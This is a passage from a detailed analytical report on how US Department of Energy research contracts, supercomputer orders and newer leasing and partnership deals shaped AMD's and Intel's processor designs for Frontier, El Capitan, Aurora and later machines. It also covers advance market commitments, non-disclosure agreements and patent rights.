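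TOP500 (2026), the ranking of the fastest supercomputers, lists 11.34 million cores for El Capitan. The chip count for El Capitan is that figure divided by 252, the combined number of CPU cores and GPU compute units in each MI300A. The speed and power per chip are calculated from that count.

In 2012, AMD predicted memory bandwidth well but badly underestimated arithmetic speed. Frontier needed far fewer processors than AMD had expected because each was four times as fast, but memory bandwidth did not increase in proportion. The 2012 concept could fetch a third of a byte for every calculation, while the MI250X can fetch about a fifteenth of a byte at peak speed. A program that spends its time waiting for data, like the flame simulation described earlier, gains very little from the extra arithmetic speed.

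### Targets and results

Frontier passed one exaflop in May 2022 and entered the ranking in June, at least two years later than the DOE had hoped in 2011.

Frontier also met the power target of 20 megawatts per exaflop, though by less than the Exascale Computing Project's figure of 14.5 suggests. According to The Next Platform, Oak Ridge expected before the launch that Frontier would draw 29 megawatts at full power and have a theoretical peak of two exaflops, which gives 14.5. On the LINPACK benchmark, Frontier used 19.2 megawatts per exaflop in 2022. By November 2026 that had fallen to 18.2, based on the 1.353 exaflops and 24.61 megawatts listed in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). El Capitan uses 16.4 megawatts per exaflop. AMD met the target with both machines, though the delay helped by giving it newer manufacturing processes.

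Oak Ridge National Laboratory's supercomputer Jaguar managed 328 million calculations a second per watt in 2009, according to the laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*. At that efficiency, an exaflop would have taken about three gigawatts. A 2008 study for the US defence research agency DARPA projected that an exaflop would take 68 to 155 megawatts with the technology of 2015. *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021), from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, says the US Department of Energy then spent more than $300 million on six companies, and argues that Frontier proves the effort worked.

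Frontier beat a projection for 2015, but it dates from 2022, so comparing it with other machines is a better way to judge what the funding did. Intel and AMD both took part in all five Forward rounds, yet Aurora, which uses Intel's processors, draws 38.2 megawatts per exaflop. China's LineShine draws 19.2, the same as Frontier at its launch, and its designers had no part in the DOE's programmes. DOE funding was evidently not enough to meet the target, and a company could meet it without that funding. But LineShine first appeared in the ranking in 2026, four years after Frontier. AMD's lead could be due partly to the research contracts and partly to its engineers and its access to advanced factories.

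Frontier fell far short of the DOE's target of 128 petabytes of memory. Its nodes hold about 4.8 petabytes of stacked memory and the same amount of ordinary memory, for a total of 9.6. Counting the flash drives in the nodes raises this to 42.5, a third of the target. *Frontier* estimates that memory already accounts for over a quarter of the machine's cost, so the laboratory could hardly have bought much more. AMD had hoped that non-volatile memory would fill this gap cheaply, but neither it nor any substitute did.

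The DOE had asked for 300 petaflops on less regular programs but left the choice of program open, so whether Frontier met the target depends on the program. Loh and colleagues point to a search for hidden connections in millions of medical papers, which ran at more than an exaflop. On HPCG, a benchmark designed to resemble simulations with irregular memory use, the best result in the world in June 2026 was LineShine's 22 petaflops, less than a tenth of the target, according to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026).

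### From El Capitan to commercial AI

AMD finally built the APU, called the MI300A, for El Capitan. It has six GPU chiplets and three CPU chiplets stacked on four I/O dies, with eight memory stacks alongside. AMD designed a new I/O die for it instead of reusing the one from its server processors, as it had for the fourth EHP.

AMD could now use the stacking that had been impossible for Frontier, largely because of its commercial products. It had already sold PC and server processors with extra cache bonded on top, and it used the same basic bonding process for the MI300A. *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024), an AMD conference presentation, dates the earlier steps: stacked memory in 2015, several dies in one package in 2017 and chiplets in 2019.

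Shared memory can speed up a suitable program. In AMD's tests with OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, one MI300A ran 2.75 times as fast as one MI250X. The MI300A also has faster arithmetic and memory, so only part of the gain comes from avoiding copies between CPU and GPU.

AMD made a commercial AI accelerator, the MI300X, from almost the same parts as the MI300A. It replaced the three CPU chiplets with two more GPU chiplets, which raised the number of GPU compute units from 228 to 304, and used taller memory stacks to increase memory capacity from 128 to 192 gigabytes. Large language models need both the compute and the memory. The two chips use the same I/O dies, so every MI300X contains disabled connections for CPU chiplets. AMD also fitted connections for the MI300A into empty space on the CPU chiplet it sells in ordinary servers.

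These leftover circuits are physical evidence that El Capitan's processor and AMD's commercial chips developed together, but commercial demand also shaped the government's processor. The DOE's research programme began with a processor for science, and the one the weapons laboratory received was designed for AI as well. Smith and colleagues say that demand for machine-learning products steered AMD's plans for its second generation of exascale chips. The GPU's design supports this. Compared with the MI250X, each compute unit does twice as many 16-bit matrix operations per clock tick and adds an 8-bit floating-point format for AI, while its FP64 rates are unchanged.

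At least one other large customer uses the MI300A. The Italian energy company Eni has it in HPC7, which ranked sixth in the world in June 2026. For AI, though, AMD has continued to make GPUs that work beside separate CPUs. Oak Ridge's Lux, which opened to users in November 2026, pairs AMD's MI355X GPUs with EPYC server CPUs, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). AMD's main AI products still use the EHP's chiplets and stacked memory, but not the combination of CPU and GPU that gave the EHP its name.

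### Which ideas succeeded, and whose were they?

| Idea | Outcome | Other reasons for AMD to pursue it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU sharing memory | Adopted, partly in Frontier and fully in the MI300A | AMD already sold consumer APUs |
| Memory stacked beside the GPU | Adopted in both | Graphics products were well advanced in 2012 |
| Chiplets | Adopted in both | Lower costs across its server and PC processors |
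| GPUs without graphics circuits | Adopted; now a separate AMD product line | AI customers don't need graphics either |
| Processors stacked on other dies | Too early for Frontier, adopted in the MI300A | Commercial CPUs with stacked cache |
| Processing in memory | Premature | Other companies have since announced products |
| Optical links in the package | Premature | Start-ups are building prototypes |
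| Memory on top of the GPU | Abandoned because of heat and difficult assembly | More memory in a small package |
| Non-volatile second tier | Abandoned for these machines | Fear that ordinary memory would stop improving |

Given the right-hand column, it is hard to claim that the DOE started any of the successful ideas in the first three rows. AMD demonstrated its first consumer APU in October 2010, nine months before the DOE's request for information. In August 2012, a month after the first contract, AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, presented the APU as the company's "platform of choice" for new software in general (Papermaster (2012), in *The Surround Computing Era*).

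In a November 2011 talk, Chuck Moore of AMD said he wanted to put stacked memory between the CPU, the GPU and main memory, according to PC Perspective's *A look into AMD's future* (2011). *AMD pins exascale vision on Fusion APUs* (Glossner, 2011) relays a report that connected these plans with exascale computing. The talk came before any DOE money, which also suggests that the funding didn't prompt the plans. But the department's questions may already have shaped Moore's thinking, because he had guided AMD's response to the DOE's request, which was due that September.

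AMD's commercial plans did not quickly produce a large APU. In 2015 the company told investors about server APUs with several teraflops of performance and stacked memory, according to TOP500 (2016). AMD announced the MI300A only in December 2023, with the El Capitan project as its leading customer. AMD's Michael Schulte calls the chip the first APU optimised for HPC and machine learning. AMD clearly wanted to build such a chip without being asked, but it may have needed a public customer to make it worthwhile.

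Software is a more likely case of public money speeding up work AMD would have done eventually. When the programmes began, tools for writing programs that use a CPU and a GPU together were rudimentary. AMD adapted the laboratories' proxies and programming tools to its GPUs, and Schulte told the Exascale Computing Project that early feedback from DOE users helped drive its software strategy. The resulting platform, ROCm, also runs PyTorch and other widely used AI software, so commercial customers who train models on AMD's chips benefit from work AMD did partly for nuclear and climate simulations.

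The change that the laboratories most plausibly helped start was in memory. AMD and the laboratories studied how often processors and memory failed in working supercomputers. The research helped AMD persuade the memory industry to improve error correction in HBM3, a generation of stacked memory, and to make the new design an industry standard. Any chipmaker that uses HBM3 can benefit, including AMD's rivals. The laboratories contributed failure records from very large machines, which AMD would have struggled to collect alone at the time. Large cloud companies could perhaps have provided similar data later.

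The money may have had its largest effect on AMD as a company. The Exascale Computing Project calls PathForward's funding of AMD "essential" to Frontier, and in The Next Platform's view, AMD's present CPU and GPU business grew out of the earlier contracts. If AMD would otherwise have given up on data-centre GPUs, the DOE helped create a second major American supplier of AI accelerators, which matters more than any single feature. This is plausible given how weak AMD was in 2012. But the company's later success with server CPUs and the Frontier order also gave it reasons to continue, and the published accounts don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

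AMD's internal plans from before July 2011 would help show what the funding changed, especially if they included how many engineers it meant to assign to large APUs and when it expected to sell those chips. It would also help to know when AMD's product teams took up ideas from the contract reports. AMD cannot be compared with an unfunded American rival, because the DOE also paid Intel and NVIDIA. The AMD proposals that the DOE rejected might offer the fairest test. If AMD developed those ideas just as quickly with its own money, the contracts probably changed little, but if it dropped them or delayed them for years, the DOE's influence was much greater than one can tell from the finished chips.

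## What can a promise to buy change?

The research contracts paid AMD to explore ideas that it could later drop, as it did with non-volatile memory, but an order for a supercomputer obliges the vendor to deliver a working machine. Laboratories often place the order about three years ahead, while the vendor is still designing the processors, so the order can affect the design.

A buyer of finished chips can test them, compare prices and have them running within months, but it can't change the design. A laboratory that orders years ahead has to rely on predictions when it chooses a chip, but it can ask for design changes, and the vendor can count on a large customer when deciding what to build.

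### Bidding for machines that do not exist yet

Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore began buying supercomputers together in 2012, under the name CORAL. Joint buying gave vendors fewer requests to answer and let the laboratories pool research money and expertise, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2014). Vendors submitted proposals in February 2014 for machines due in 2017 or 2018. Eight teams of technical experts checked the proposals, and a buying team picked the two that offered the best value. The laboratories planned to give each winner a research and development contract alongside its contracts for computers.

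CORAL's requirements described whole machines. Each needed at least 100 petaflops of peak speed and 4 petabytes of memory, could draw no more than 20 megawatts, and had to run at least six days between failures that needed human help. The laboratories gave most weight to speed on their own test programs. They wanted four times the speed of their existing machines on programs that fill the whole computer, and six times on large batches of smaller runs. Vendors could choose the processor. IBM won the Oak Ridge and Livermore orders with a design that used NVIDIA's GPUs, and Intel won Argonne's with a many-core processor called Knights Hill.

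The three laboratories repeated the exercise in 2018 as CORAL-2, which led to Frontier and El Capitan. insideHPC's *DOE Issues RFP for Exascale Supercomputers* (2018) gives the main figures. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 2024 tender for Discovery, Frontier's successor, followed a similar pattern, and the laboratory published its requirements in the *OLCF-6 Technical Requirements Document* (2024).

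| | CORAL | CORAL-2 | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender | Proposals due February 2014 | Opened April 2018 | Opened July 2024 |
| Planned delivery | 2017–18 | 2021–23 | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Expected price per machine | About $125 million | $400–600 million | About $500 million |
| Speed | At least 100 petaflops | At least 1,300 petaflops | Largest gain on test programs favoured |
| Power | Up to 20 MW | Up to 40 MW, preferably 20–30 | 30–40 MW, including storage |

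CORAL-2 also asked for at least 8 petabytes of memory, including at least 5 of fast memory beside the processors, according to The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals*. Frontier has about 9.6 petabytes, half of it fast. That is close to the request but doesn't prove the request changed AMD's plans. The laboratories had been discussing designs with vendors under the Forward programmes for six years, and they may have asked for what they already knew someone could supply.

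The promise to buy the CORAL-2 machines depended on money that Congress had not yet provided. Nextgov's *DOE commits to more exascale* (2018) reported that no funding was available for any of the machines when the tender opened. Livermore planned to pay for its machine directly, while Oak Ridge planned a lease-to-own arrangement financed by a third party. A vendor that started reserving engineers and chip area at that point risked losing the bid, and also risked Congress not funding the machines.

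Oak Ridge's Frontier had to have a different architecture from Aurora, the exascale machine that Intel was by then designing for Argonne. This condition probably mattered more to the chip market than any of the technical figures. The DOE likes to have two major architectures from two strong contractors, so that a single failure doesn't leave it without a large computer. The Next Platform named IBM and NVIDIA as the likely favourites and listed AMD only as a possible contender. AMD and Cray won, and the large order gave AMD's data-centre GPUs a major customer when they had few.

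### How firm is the specification?

Discovery's tender sorted requirements by priority. A bidder had to meet every "mandatory" requirement to be considered. "Target" requirements, ranked from one to three, counted in the evaluation, but a bidder could miss some and still win. The only mandatory item in the hardware section was a detailed description of the machine. Oak Ridge called it "highly desirable" to have more fast memory than Frontier, and more bandwidth to that memory. Bidders had to estimate how fast each processor would multiply matrices in each number format, but the tender set no minimum speeds.

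Bidders also did not have to guarantee their performance targets right away. Nine to twelve months before delivery, the laboratory and the winner were to settle the final configuration, based on prices and the state of the technology, and make the targets binding. By then the vendor would normally have taped out the processor, so it would be too late for Oak Ridge to ask for new circuits. The laboratory could still change the number of racks, the amount of memory or the speed of the network, which it had asked bidders to price as options.

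It makes sense to leave the targets soft, because a vendor can't know three years ahead exactly how fast a chip will run or what its memory will cost. If every figure were binding from the start, bidders would promise less or charge more to cover the risk. But soft targets give the laboratory less protection if the vendor later trims a feature.

Storage is easier to specify than a processor. In February 2024, Oak Ridge cut the time allowed for saving a running program's data from five minutes to one, which raised the required speed from 4.5 to 22.5 terabytes a second. A vendor can meet much of such an increase by installing more drives, but has no similarly easy way to make an existing processor do five times as much.

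Timing also limits what a laboratory can ask for during the competition. When the Discovery tender opened on 19 July 2024, a quiet period began in which vendors could discuss the machine with Oak Ridge only through its procurement manager (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2024). Proposals were due six weeks later. In that time a vendor can describe a chip it is already planning, and perhaps offer a variant, but it has far too little time to work out a new one with the laboratory's scientists. That discussion has to happen before the tender or after the award.

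The laboratory tests the machine after it arrives and before accepting it. The tests for Discovery include benchmarks, deliberately caused failures, and long runs to check stability. Any requirement in the specification can become a test, and the bidder can't limit which capabilities Oak Ridge examines. The vendor is paid as it reaches agreed milestones, so late or inadequate work delays payment. Testing and staged payment give the laboratory strong influence over whether the machine works, but much less over how the processor achieves the result.

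### What the development money bought

The laboratories add a separate contract for non-recurring engineering (NRE) when they want something the vendor would not otherwise develop in time. Oak Ridge announced in a federal tender listing that a single request would cover both the CORAL-2 machines and their NRE (SAM Daily, 2018).

The Frontier contract was worth more than $600 million. *AMD's tech to power new supercomputer for Department of Energy* (Cobler, 2019) reports that this covered technology development, a centre of excellence to help scientists adapt their programs, several early systems, the main machine and years of support. The Next Platform divided the total into $500 million for the machine and $100 million for non-recurring engineering on processors, storage, networking and software.

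A development cost of $100 million comes to about $2,700 for each of Frontier's 37,632 accelerators. A vendor that paid this cost itself and expected no other customer for the work would have to add that much to the price of every accelerator, and would lose the whole sum if the order fell through. Under an NRE contract, the laboratory pays for the development as it happens, so the vendor can price the chips closer to what they cost to make.

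It is much harder to establish which parts of the hardware the money changed. The published description of the award mentions a customised EPYC processor, and Frontier's CPU has the custom I/O die described earlier. The die is a natural use of NRE money because few other customers needed it and AMD could add it without redesigning the cores. The Department of Energy also described several of Frontier's technologies as co-designed for its users. But neither account gives an amount for each component, so the link between the money and the die is an inference.

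The draft contract for Discovery, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *OLCF-6 Draft Non-Recurring Engineering Subcontract* (2024), sets a fixed price, and the laboratory releases funds milestone by milestone. A vendor that starts on a milestone before the laboratory has funded it does so at its own risk. The vendor must notify the laboratory and get its consent before moving key staff to another programme. Its invoices have to show its own share of the price but not its actual costs or hours, although the laboratory may audit them. An outsider reading the invoices would therefore learn what the government paid for a feature, but not necessarily what the feature cost the vendor.

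The sample milestones in the draft are all for software. They belong to a centre of excellence, where the vendor's specialists and laboratory staff adapt important programs to the new machine. This work runs from the signing of the contract until two years after final acceptance. It was up to the vendor to propose any hardware development, and the DOE expected to award an NRE contract only if needed. Not all of the NRE budget should therefore be counted as money for changing a chip.

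Frontier's early systems also served mainly to prepare software. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (2023) describes machines with three successive generations of AMD accelerators, the MI60, MI100 and MI250X, which were open only to teams that had signed non-disclosure agreements. The last, Crusher, had 192 nodes identical to Frontier's, with 768 accelerators in total. Programmers could find problems in AMD's compilers and libraries years before the full machine arrived, but the chips they worked on were already finished, so it was too late to change the circuits.

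The competition did secure a good deal on speed. The Next Platform attributed AMD's win to performance and price, noting that the promised 1.5 exaflops was more than many people had expected even at the top of the budget. The TOP500 entry for *Frontier* lists a theoretical peak of 2.06 exaflops, which is above the promised figure, and a LINPACK benchmark result of 1.35, which is below it. Whether AMD exceeded its commitment depends on which measure the contract used.

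### Aurora

Argonne made the same kind of commitment as Oak Ridge but did not get the machine it ordered. Intel was to deliver Aurora, built around its Knights Hill processor, at about the same time as the other CORAL machines. Intel cancelled Knights Hill in 2017, and the DOE changed the contract instead of ending it. Under the new terms, Intel and Cray would build Argonne an exascale machine for 2021, three years later than first planned but far more powerful.

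Aurora's replacement processor, a large GPU that Intel eventually sold as the Data Center GPU Max, was late too, because of problems with Intel's manufacturing. In its *FY 2023 Congressional Budget Justification* (2022), the Department of Energy still planned only to test a second exascale machine in the coming budget year, while the first was to be in operation. Intel and HPE, which had bought Cray, finished installing the processors in June 2023. A year later Aurora ranked second in the world, but only early users had access. Argonne opened it to the wider research community in January 2025, more than six years after the date in the original order.

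Intel appears to have paid heavily for the delay. The Next Platform's *First Look At Oak Ridge’s “Frontier” Exascaler* gives Aurora's budget as $500 million and estimates that Argonne paid about $200 million for the machine. The difference matches a charge of about $300 million that Intel recorded on its federal business in late 2021. Neither the difference nor the charge is an official penalty, and an accounting charge can cover other losses, so missing the deadline could have cost Intel more or less than this.

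A discount of that size is worth a lot to a laboratory, though higher electricity bills offset part of it. The Next Platform uses a rule of thumb of $1 per watt per year for electricity. Aurora draws about 39 megawatts on LINPACK and Frontier about 25, so Aurora costs roughly $14 million a year more to run, or $70 million over five years. The discount also doesn't make up for the years when scientists had no machine.

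Argonne's order for the Aurora supercomputer may well have influenced the processor Intel built for it. Intel wanted a data-centre GPU anyway, to compete with NVIDIA, but without Aurora it would have had less reason to make such a large one for scientific work. The influence did not last. Intel cancelled the planned successor, Rialto Bridge, in March 2023, and ended its line of GPUs for HPC in January 2025, when it decided not to sell the next design, Falcon Shores.

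The contract entitled Argonne to one machine, but it could not oblige Intel to keep developing a product that too few other customers wanted. Scientists who had spent years adapting programs to Aurora had no newer chip of the same family to move to. The DOE's policy of buying more than one architecture protected it. Oak Ridge and Livermore had IBM and NVIDIA machines in place while Argonne waited, and Frontier became the first exascale computer instead of Aurora.

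### Advance market commitments

CORAL's laboratories chose their vendors first and then waited for the chips. An advance market commitment reverses that order. The buyer publishes a specification, a price and a quantity, and makes a binding promise to buy from a company that meets them. Companies develop the product at their own expense, and the buyer pays nothing if none succeeds.

In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers already had suitable vaccines at a late stage of development, so the money probably did more to expand production than to start new research.

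Suppose a start-up needs £60 million to develop an accelerator, and each one then costs £4,000 to make. The government promises to buy 10,000 at £12,000 each, for a total of £120 million. If the chip passes the test, the company spends £40 million on manufacturing and has £80 million left, which covers the development cost and leaves a profit of £20 million.

But if the chip has only a 50% chance of passing, the company's expected income after manufacturing costs is £40 million, less than it must spend on development. It needs at least a 75% chance to break even. The government could attract the company by raising the price to £16,000, or by keeping the price at £12,000 and paying £20 million of the development cost in advance, as an NRE contract would.

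| | Higher price | Lower price plus development money |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays if the chip succeeds | £160 million | £140 million |
| Government pays if the chip fails | Nothing | £20 million |
| Government's average cost at even odds | £80 million | £80 million |
| Company's result if the chip succeeds | £60 million profit | £40 million profit |
| Company's result if the chip fails | £60 million loss | £40 million loss |

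On average, both offers cost the government the same and let the company break even, but they differ in who loses money if the chip fails. A large company with many products can accept the higher price and carry the risk. A start-up has to persuade investors to put up £60 million before it has sold anything, so £20 million in advance may be worth more to it than a larger payment three years later. Sales to other customers would help in either case. If the company could sell another 10,000 chips at £8,000 each, it would earn the extra £40 million it needs without any change to the original offer.

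The government can influence the design only through the specification, which is unusually difficult to write for AI chips. A fixed standard may be out of date by the time a company meets it, since large vendors now release new chips every year. If the government instead requires the chip to match the best product on sale at delivery, the company has to bet on how fast its rivals will improve. A narrow specification may also produce a chip that only the government wants, while a broad one may reward a company for a chip it would have built anyway.

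In November 2025, the UK government announced an advance market commitment of up to £100 million for AI hardware, promising to be a first customer for British companies whose chips reach a set standard of performance. At the £12,000 price in the example, £100 million buys about 8,300 chips and leaves the maker roughly £67 million after manufacturing. A company with no other customers would need a 90% chance of success to justify spending £60 million on development. This assumes that one company receives all the money, and each would get much less if several shared it.

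The development cost in the example is similar to the $50–75 million that SemiAnalysis reported for start-ups using an older manufacturing process. A chip on the newest process could cost several times as much. The British scheme is therefore too small to pay for a rival to NVIDIA's main products, but it could help a company that has nearly finished its chip and needs a respected first customer, or one whose investors expect large commercial sales later. The announced amount is also a maximum, so a start-up can't count on it as income. The government bought no chips when it announced the scheme, and a company can design for the scheme only once it knows the test, the price and how many chips the government will buy.

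### Leases, standard products and memoranda

The DOE's newer deals belong to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. Several give the laboratories computers much sooner than CORAL did, by using chips that vendors already sell.

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is the main example. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) describes a model in which the department and its partners both invest and share the computing power, cutting the time to build a machine from years to months. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at the laboratory, told GovCIO Media in *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026) that Oak Ridge leases and operates Lux and provides the data, space, power and cooling.

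When the DOE announced Lux in October 2025, it planned to deploy the machine early in 2026. By May 2026 the target was July, and Lux opened to users in November. Even with that delay, Lux took about a year from announcement to opening, compared with more than three years for Frontier.

To get Lux quickly, Oak Ridge gave up any say over the design of its processor. Lux uses AMD's standard MI355X, and AMD had already halved the FP64 speed of that accelerator's matrix units. Oak Ridge could choose how many to take and what software to run, and could tell AMD what it wanted in a later generation.

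Leasing did not cause this lack of influence. Oak Ridge had planned a lease-to-own arrangement for Frontier, and the documents for Discovery include a draft lease. A laboratory can still ask for changes if it agrees to a lease three years before delivery, but not if it buys finished chips, even outright.

Argonne's Solstice and Equinox also rely on standard products. NVIDIA is helping the laboratory build both, and Ian Buck, who runs the company's HPC business, said that Argonne would get the same hardware and software as the major AI laboratories. Scientists who want to run commercial AI software benefit from the work that other customers have put into it. After waiting years for a processor that Intel then abandoned, Argonne has moved to chips that have a large commercial market and that NVIDIA did not design specifically for the laboratory.

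The memoranda of understanding that the DOE signed with 24 organisations in December 2025 are looser still, because none of them commits anyone to buy a chip. The signatories had either answered a request for information or already had projects with the department, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). They include chip designers such as AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel and NVIDIA, but also the consultancy Accenture and the prize foundation XPRIZE. The DOE specified that products made for the mission must not depend on one computer architecture. That could strengthen its position in later purchases by making it easier to change supplier, but it doesn't require vendors to build any particular feature.

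| Arrangement | What the government commits to | State of the chip | Say over its design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance order with NRE | One large machine and part of the development cost | Planned or in design | Real but limited, mostly before the design freeze |
| Advance market commitment | Buying whatever passes a test | May not exist | Only through the test |
| Lux | A lease, with space, power and cooling | On sale | None over the current chip |
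| Solstice and Equinox | Hosting and using standard systems | Standard commercial product | None over the current chip |
| Memoranda | Cooperation | Any | None by themselves |

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, presented the change as deliberate. "The government is not going to design the new biggest machines," he said in May 2026, arguing that government and industry have different strengths and should make deals quickly. The department still uses the older method, however. When it announced Discovery together with Lux, it described Discovery as a traditional procurement, with AMD processors that were not yet available.

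The Genesis Mission has a lot of money, but little of it pays for influence over processors. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities from more than 15 agencies. The item closest to chip design is a DOE project that will apply AI to manufacturing and test data to speed up research on materials and more efficient microelectronics. The project includes no order for chips, though it may affect how companies make them many years from now.

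Some of the money also flows from the vendors to the laboratories. In October 2026 eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium, including $1 billion from NVIDIA and $500 million from AMD (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Under CORAL-2 the government paid vendors to adapt their technology to its scientists' programs, whereas NVIDIA and AMD are now using credits to pay for scientists to adapt their programs to chips the two companies already make.

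## Who owns and who may see what the partners learn?

The DOE's research contracts and advance orders both depend on vendors telling laboratory staff about unannounced chips. Vendors do this under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which the recipient promises to keep information secret and use it only for an agreed purpose.

A roadmap is most useful to a rival early on, while the rival is still planning its own next chip and can copy a new feature in the same generation. After the design freeze, it has to wait for the next one. Vendors also worry that customers may stop buying the current chip if they hear that a much better one is a year away.

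### What a laboratory can do with a secret roadmap

Suppose a vendor tells a laboratory that a processor due in four years will have less memory per core than the laboratory's simulations need. If the vendor is still planning the chip, staff can run their programs on its simulator, measure the slowdown and ask for more memory. If the vendor refuses, programmers have several years to reduce the software's memory use, and the buying team can look for another supplier. A laboratory that found out only when the chip went on sale would have to rewrite its software in a hurry or buy something else.

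The NDA doesn't oblige the vendor to change anything. Laboratory staff can object before tape-out, but the vendor will listen only if their argument is good or it wants the laboratory's next order.

Staff also can't pass on what they have learned. In its 2024 call for New Frontiers proposals, Oak Ridge National Laboratory warned that current technology roadmaps threatened to disrupt the development of the DOE's scientific software at great cost. The lab named no vendor, chip or feature, so a university physicist who will have to use the same chips couldn't learn from the warning how to prepare.

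### Working with several competitors at once

Each PathForward vendor had a separate contract and a separate group to review its work. The groups drew their members from the project's six core laboratories, according to the Exascale Computing Project, so specialists from all six could check a milestone report.

New Frontiers allows similarly wide access. The programme's draft contract, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *UT-Battelle, LLC Fixed Price Subcontract (All)* (2023), lets Oak Ridge share the vendor's reports, data, software and correspondence with Argonne, Berkeley, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, and with the US government. This gives the vendor better reviewers and saves the laboratories from paying twice for the same research. But many of the people reading a vendor's plans may also be reading its rivals' plans.

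Si Hammond, then a technical representative at Sandia, told the Exascale Computing Project that working with several companies at once helped the laboratories attract talented staff. It should also improve their advice, because someone who has seen three designs can tell a common problem from one company's mistake.

An adviser can reveal a secret without handing over a document. Suppose an adviser knows that one company has solved the heat problem in stacked memory. When a second company says it has rejected stacking because of heat, the adviser might ask whether it has looked at the problem recently. That question alone could save the second company months of work.

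A laboratory can reduce this risk by assigning different people to competing vendors, or by telling staff to base their questions only on the laboratory's own programs. The DOE's public accounts of the Forward programmes describe separate review groups but no rule for a person who advises two competitors. Proxy applications help because a laboratory can give every vendor the same program without revealing how any of them plans to run it.

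The rules are stricter during a competition. Oak Ridge National Laboratory answered bidders' questions in a public document, *New Frontiers RFP Q&A*, and reworded some questions so that readers could not connect them with a particular firm. It refused to exempt bidders from disclosing organisational conflicts of interest. It expected vendors to do all the research at their own sites, and did not offer them places for their staff at Oak Ridge or time on Frontier. These limits keep competitors apart, but they leave less room for the informal joint work that helped the earlier programmes.

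### How long do the results stay secret?

Under the first FastForward contracts, the U.S. Department of Energy expected vendors to deliver detailed reports on their technical work, its results and the lessons learned, but generally no hardware or software.

Law and DOE policy favour publishing technical data that the public has paid for, but many companies would have been reluctant to sign if competitors could read the reports immediately. The laboratories needed all the relevant data to do their work, so the department did not ask for less information. Instead, it delayed publication by up to five years, with exceptions such as requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Those requests may still fail, because the Act exempts trade secrets.

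For CORAL-2, the U.S. Department of Energy let vendors mark the data they wanted to protect, and the laboratories promised not to distribute it publicly for five years.

A five-year delay before a report becomes public may be too short for early research, even if it seems excessive for a chip near tape-out in a market where vendors release a new chip every year. FastForward paid for technology that vendors might sell in five to ten years, so a report could become public before the product reached the market. The DOE could set the delay according to how far the idea is from sale.

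The limit also covers only data developed under the contract. A report may mix such data with plans that the vendor made at its own expense, and someone has to separate the two before publication. For Arm, a PathForward subcontractor, the U.S. Department of Energy took the data terms from a 2016 waiver, which again allowed up to five years of protection. Vendors had finished all their PathForward milestones by October 2021, so on the same terms, protection for even the last reports would have ended by October 2026.

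### The PathForward assessment

The laboratories prepared two assessments of PathForward. The full one gives the final status of every project and evaluates each vendor's progress on the main problems of exascale computing. Because it contains vendors' secrets, the public has only the *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*, which covers the results, their effect on products and the lessons for future programmes as far as confidentiality allows. Its eight authors all worked at the six laboratories that had reviewed the contracts, so the laboratories were judging their own programme, and outsiders cannot check their conclusions against the evidence for each vendor.

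The Exascale Computing Project cites the companion for the claim, mentioned earlier, that the research made several exascale bids more competitive. It also cites the companion for Intel's research into connecting storage servers directly to the network between the processors without making stored data less safe or reducing computing power. It gives no measurements for either. On its PathForward page, the project presents the confidential CORAL-2 bids as evidence that the programme kept vendors focused on scientific simulation.

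Participants have made some of the lessons public by talking about them. Jim Sexton of IBM valued having time to think about ideas without worrying about what the company would sell in the next three months. Kothe warns that absorbing research into a formal project can favour short-term results.

PathForward's formal test of success was the number of milestones completed. Vendors met all 267, but according to Kothe they had to meet only 80%, so the programme would have passed even if they had missed 53. The Exascale Computing Project also cautions that milestones varied greatly in scope and cost, so the counts for different vendors are not comparable, and the total is a poor guide to what each company achieved.

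Independent reviewers could sign NDAs, read the full assessment and publish combined totals for all six companies. The most useful figures would be how many funded ideas were already on a vendor's roadmap, how many reached a product and how many the vendors dropped. With only six companies, a rival might guess which company some of the numbers came from, but the totals would reveal far less than the reports.

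### Patents and software

When the DOE pays a large company for research, the government normally owns any resulting inventions. The department waives this right under the cost-sharing rule described earlier. The Department of Energy (2024) offered the same terms for Oak Ridge's purchase of Discovery.

| Company under New Frontiers | Who owns inventions made under the contract |
|---|---|
| Small American business | The company, under a law called the Bayh-Dole Act |
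| Large American company that pays at least 40% | The company, through the waiver |
| Large American company that pays less | The government, unless the DOE agrees to a separate waiver |
| Foreign-owned company | The government, unless the DOE agrees to a waiver |

The government keeps some rights even when the company owns the patent. Under the New Frontiers terms, the U.S. Department of Energy has a licence to use the invention for government purposes and must approve any transfer of the patent. It also has "march-in rights", which let it have the invention licensed to others if, for example, the owner makes no serious effort to bring it to market.

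The company can claim copyright in software it writes under the contract. The government may copy, modify and run the software but may not give it to the public unless the company stops trying to sell it or the DOE uses its march-in rights. Under the stricter 2016 waiver, vendors had to release original software as open source, though they could sell new versions of programs they already owned.

The government's licence gives it little protection if a vendor abandons a chip. The licence covers only inventions made under the contract, but a working processor also depends on the vendor's older patents, its unpublished design files and the engineers who understand them. Argonne could hardly have used such a licence to get another company to continue Intel's GPU line.

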